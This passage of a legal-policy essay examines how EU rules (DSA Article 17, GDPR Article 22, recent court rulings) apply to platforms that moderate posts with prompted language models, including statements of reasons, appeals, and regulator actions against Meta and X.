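Small firms are exempt from the rules on complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement but not from Article 17. A small forum that moderates with a prompted model therefore has to explain a removal but doesn't have to offer either kind of appeal.

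### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

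Whether this covers moderation depends largely on how serious the effect is. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Losing an account that provides someone's income is plausibly comparable to these, but losing one mild post about lawns probably isn't.

Having a person click to confirm a decision may not take it outside Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's top court treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, a moderation decision might still count as automated if the moderator almost always follows the model's score. But the ruling concerned contracts, and it is uncertain whether it extends to moderation.

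In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people can learn about such a decision. A phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The credit company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested her credit was good.

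The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because she couldn't easily understand either. The complexity of the system didn't excuse the company from explaining it. The company also had to explain the difference between the result it had described to her and the real one. Trade secrets can limit what a company discloses, but it shouldn't refuse all information because of them.

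The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have affected the result. A platform can do something similar with a removed post by replacing a word and running the model again. This explanation comes from testing the model instead of asking it for a reason, so it avoids unfaithful self-explanations.

The right to this explanation applies mainly to decisions under Article 22, so it would rarely help someone who lost a single post. It is more likely to matter when a platform closes an account or cuts off someone's earnings.

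### A statement of reasons for one removed post

Suppose a platform's rules forbid insults to people's character based on their nationality. A small classifier flags the post "Norlanders are too lazy to mow their own lawns." A prompted model scores it 0.625, and the platform automatically removes every post that scores 0.60 or more. The platform's Article 17 statement could look like this.

| Required information | Text of the notice | Who can supply it |
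|---|---|---|
| The restriction, where it applies and for how long | "We have permanently removed your post throughout the EU." | The platform |
| The facts relied on, and how the platform found the post | "Your post calls Norlanders 'too lazy to mow their own lawns'. Our own checks found it, and nobody had reported it." | The model can quote the post; the platform's records supply the rest |
| Any use of automated means | "Software picked out your post, and a language model judged it. No person reviewed it before we removed it." | The platform |
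| The law, if the platform considers the post illegal | Not applicable, because the platform relies only on its own rules | The platform |
| The rule, if the post breaks the platform's terms, and why | "Rule 4 forbids insults to people's character based on nationality. 'Lazy' insults people's character, and your post applies it to Norlanders. You don't repeat the insult in order to condemn it." | The model can draft this; the platform must check it |
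| How to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us free of charge within six months. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court." | The platform |

The model's main contribution is the explanation of the rule, which gives the user something definite to dispute.

The model has no information about whether a user reported the post, whether a moderator looked at it or where the removal applies, unless the platform includes this in the prompt. If the model has to write the whole notice, it might make these facts up. Software should fill them in from the platform's records.

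Some other sentences would make the notice sound more convincing, but nobody could honestly include them:

- "The model removed your post because it insults people for their nationality." The model's written reason doesn't establish this. Changing "Norlanders" to "My neighbours" could show that nationality made a difference, but not that nothing else did.
- "There is a 62.5% chance that your post breaks our rules." The score means this only if the platform has checked its calibration on similar posts.
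- "Any trained moderator would have made the same decision." The platform would have to ask several moderators before it could even estimate how many would agree.

The platform could truthfully add that the post scored just above its removal threshold. It could also report a test result, such as that the model allowed the post in all ten runs without the word "lazy". These details would help a user decide whether to complain. They would also help an abuser find wording that gets through, so a platform might reasonably show them only to the reviewer. Article 17 requires reasons to be only as precise and specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances".

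### The public database of reasons

Platforms covered by Article 24 must also remove personal data from their statements and send them to the Commission's public database. Researchers can use it to study how platforms justify restrictions, but companies don't all report the same things. Husovec found that most companies don't treat labelling a post as a restriction on its visibility, while Facebook apparently does. A simple count of statements could therefore make Facebook look stricter than a competitor that moderates in the same way.

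Researchers also cannot easily use the database to check whether the reasons are true. A post can contain personal data, so a platform may have to leave out the words a researcher would need to judge the decision. Even with those words, the researcher would learn what the platform told the user but not what influenced the model.

### Complaints about Meta and X

Recent cases have focused on whether users can complain effectively. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it published preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram users did not appear to be able to explain their appeals or attach evidence, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Under such an appeals process, if the post "My uncle calls Norlanders lazy. He has never met one" were removed, its writer could not explain that the second sentence mocked her uncle.

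On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. It will add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

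Meta will also put its form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Users will be able to pick a common category, such as fraud, instead of writing a legal explanation. These changes should make reporting much easier, which could give Meta more reports to process and so increase the pressure to let models decide them.

The text box is an improvement for users whose posts a model has misread, because they can now supply the missing context, but it doesn't guarantee that a competent person will read it. The commitments described by the Commission and The Brussels Times also don't require Meta to show that the reasons it gives reflect how its systems decide. The Commission has closed two parts of the case without investigating them further, but it continues its work on deceptive advertising, disinformation and the visibility of political content.

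According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*, the October 2025 findings also covered researchers' access to data, and the Commission had by then issued preliminary findings on such access against four platforms. Better access would make it easier to check the accuracy figures that platforms publish.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has been investigating X's complaints procedures. The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026) reported in June that Musk was trying to halt the investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of turnover. In October, X lost a High Court challenge to how the regulator deals with user complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). X had argued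 that the regulator was exceeding its powers, and its defeat is not a finding that it mishandled any user's complaint.

### The UK and the US

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to let users complain when a service removes their content as illegal. Users can also complain if a service uses automated detection tools in a way its terms don't describe and this leads to a removal. But the Act doesn't require a statement of reasons as detailed as the one in Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

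The US has no comparable federal duty to explain removals. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its main feed as protected expression. A 2021 Texas law requires large platforms to explain removals and offer appeals, but the Court sent the challenge to it back to a lower court. An American user's right to an explanation therefore depends mostly on what the platform promises.

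### The human rights test

Human rights law sets standards for the restriction itself as well as the procedure. The European Convention on Human Rights sets much the same test as the covenant that Gomez and colleagues rely on. A restriction must have a basis in law (legality), pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

*ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?* (Vargas Penagos, 2024) examines moderation by language models under European human rights law. Vargas Penagos notes that freedom of expression has the same meaning and scope in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's top court calls for stronger safeguards when an automated process interferes with rights. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to take users' fundamental rights into account when they enforce their terms. Critics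 he cites object that the article leaves private companies to balance people's rights and relies heavily on users to complain.

Prompting can help with legality because the model can receive the same rules that users read. A secret prompt with different rules would lose that advantage. Protecting people from hatred is a legitimate aim, so necessity and proportionality are usually harder to establish.

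If a platform asks a model only whether a post breaks the rules, the answer doesn't show whether adding a warning label or showing the post to fewer people would be enough. The platform could set a separate penalty for each rule or ask the model to choose one, but it would then need to test those choices too. The platform would also struggle to show that automatic removal was necessary if nearly half the removals were mistakes and a quick human check could prevent many of them.

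The same concern for rights can be a reason to remove posts. Vargas Penagos points out that aggressive speech can drive its targets out of public debate. A platform that requires human review but lacks the staff to do it may protect the writers of hateful posts rather than those targets. He also warns that poor human oversight can repeat an automated system's errors and make them seem normal.

### The Oversight Board and EFF

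On 1 October, the Oversight Board announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it is working on guidance for the whole industry. In March, it had welcomed Meta's plans for their potential to reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages with little training data. It also warned about bias, invented information, and models' difficulty with sarcasm and coded language, and questioned whether the system would protect rights in a crisis.

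For its inquiry, the Board is asking for public comments on when to pass cases to people, how to test and audit the models, and what to tell users. A report will follow. The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which should let it examine problems that outsiders can't see. But the public may not be able to check its conclusions, and Meta created and funds the Board. The report would be much more useful if it included error rates by language and type of rule.

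In July 2026, York and McSherry published eight recommendations on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). They want automated tools to help human moderators instead of replacing them, and human moderators to decide appeals promptly after users have had a chance to provide context. The EFF's position on appeals is stricter than Article 20, which requires only that qualified staff supervise the decisions.

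They also want companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit their systems and outside vendors for bias, and publish human rights impact assessments. Two recommendations are for lawmakers, who should not require automated moderation or dictate platforms' designs to favour particular speech. The eight recommendations do not include showing that the reason a company gives a user caused the decision.

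EFF supports its case with leaked Meta documents reporting that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This could mean that 77% of deletions were wrong or that 77% of nonviolent posts were deleted, which are very different error rates. The figure also comes from much older systems built to detect terrorist content, so it is weak evidence about prompted models and hate speech, but it is still a good reason to audit each language separately.

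EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that permit automated removal only when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. This would let a platform automate clear cases after testing them, but the principles don't specify how much confidence is sufficient or who decides.

### What counts as a reason

Read narrowly, EU law requires a platform to identify the right rule, explain why the post breaks it, and offer an appeal that qualified people supervise. A broader reading also requires the stated reason to be the one that governed the decision. Prompted models can support the narrow requirements quite well, but their written reasons alone can't satisfy the broader one.

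The wording of Article 17 gives some support to both. The platform must explain why it considers the post incompatible with a rule, and a sound argument written after the decision can do that. But the platform must also state the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", which would be hard to reconcile with a notice citing a fact that played no part in it.

The purpose of the statement favours the narrow reading. Article 17 requires enough information for the user to challenge the decision, which an accurate quotation and a clear rule usually provide. If the cited rule doesn't justify the removal, the user can win an appeal without knowing why the model made its mistake.

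*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the broader reading because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied" and rejected an account that didn't fit the result. But the Court was interpreting the GDPR, not Article 17. It also accepted that a simple explanation could be enough, so even the broader reading wouldn't require a platform to trace a model's billions of calculations. The platform could describe the model, the policy and the threshold accurately, and report tests of what changes the verdict.

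The two readings therefore often lead to the same outcome. They differ most when a post does break the rules but the model flagged it for a bad reason. Suppose a model flags 90% of insults to Norlanders in one dialect and 40% of equivalent insults in standard English. A writer who uses the dialect receives a correct explanation of the rule, and a reviewer confirms that her post breaks it. She has no complaint about the reasons on the narrow reading, but on the broader one the platform has failed to mention that her dialect affected the decision.

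Restoring her post might not be the right remedy, since it would leave an insult online and do nothing for other users. Article 20 requires platforms to reverse a decision when the complaint shows that the post is allowed or that the user's conduct doesn't warrant the measure, and she may be unable to show either. Her stronger argument is that the platform is violating Article 14, which requires it to enforce its rules objectively.

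For most purposes, the narrow reading seems to suit individual notices better, as long as the platform doesn't present the model's argument as a record of how it decided. Unequal enforcement needs a different check, because the writer sees only her own removal and can't tell that similar posts in standard English stayed up. The Act's recitals say that the Commission should be able to appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. These experts and auditors could test the platform's own model and prompt on matched posts in both dialects.
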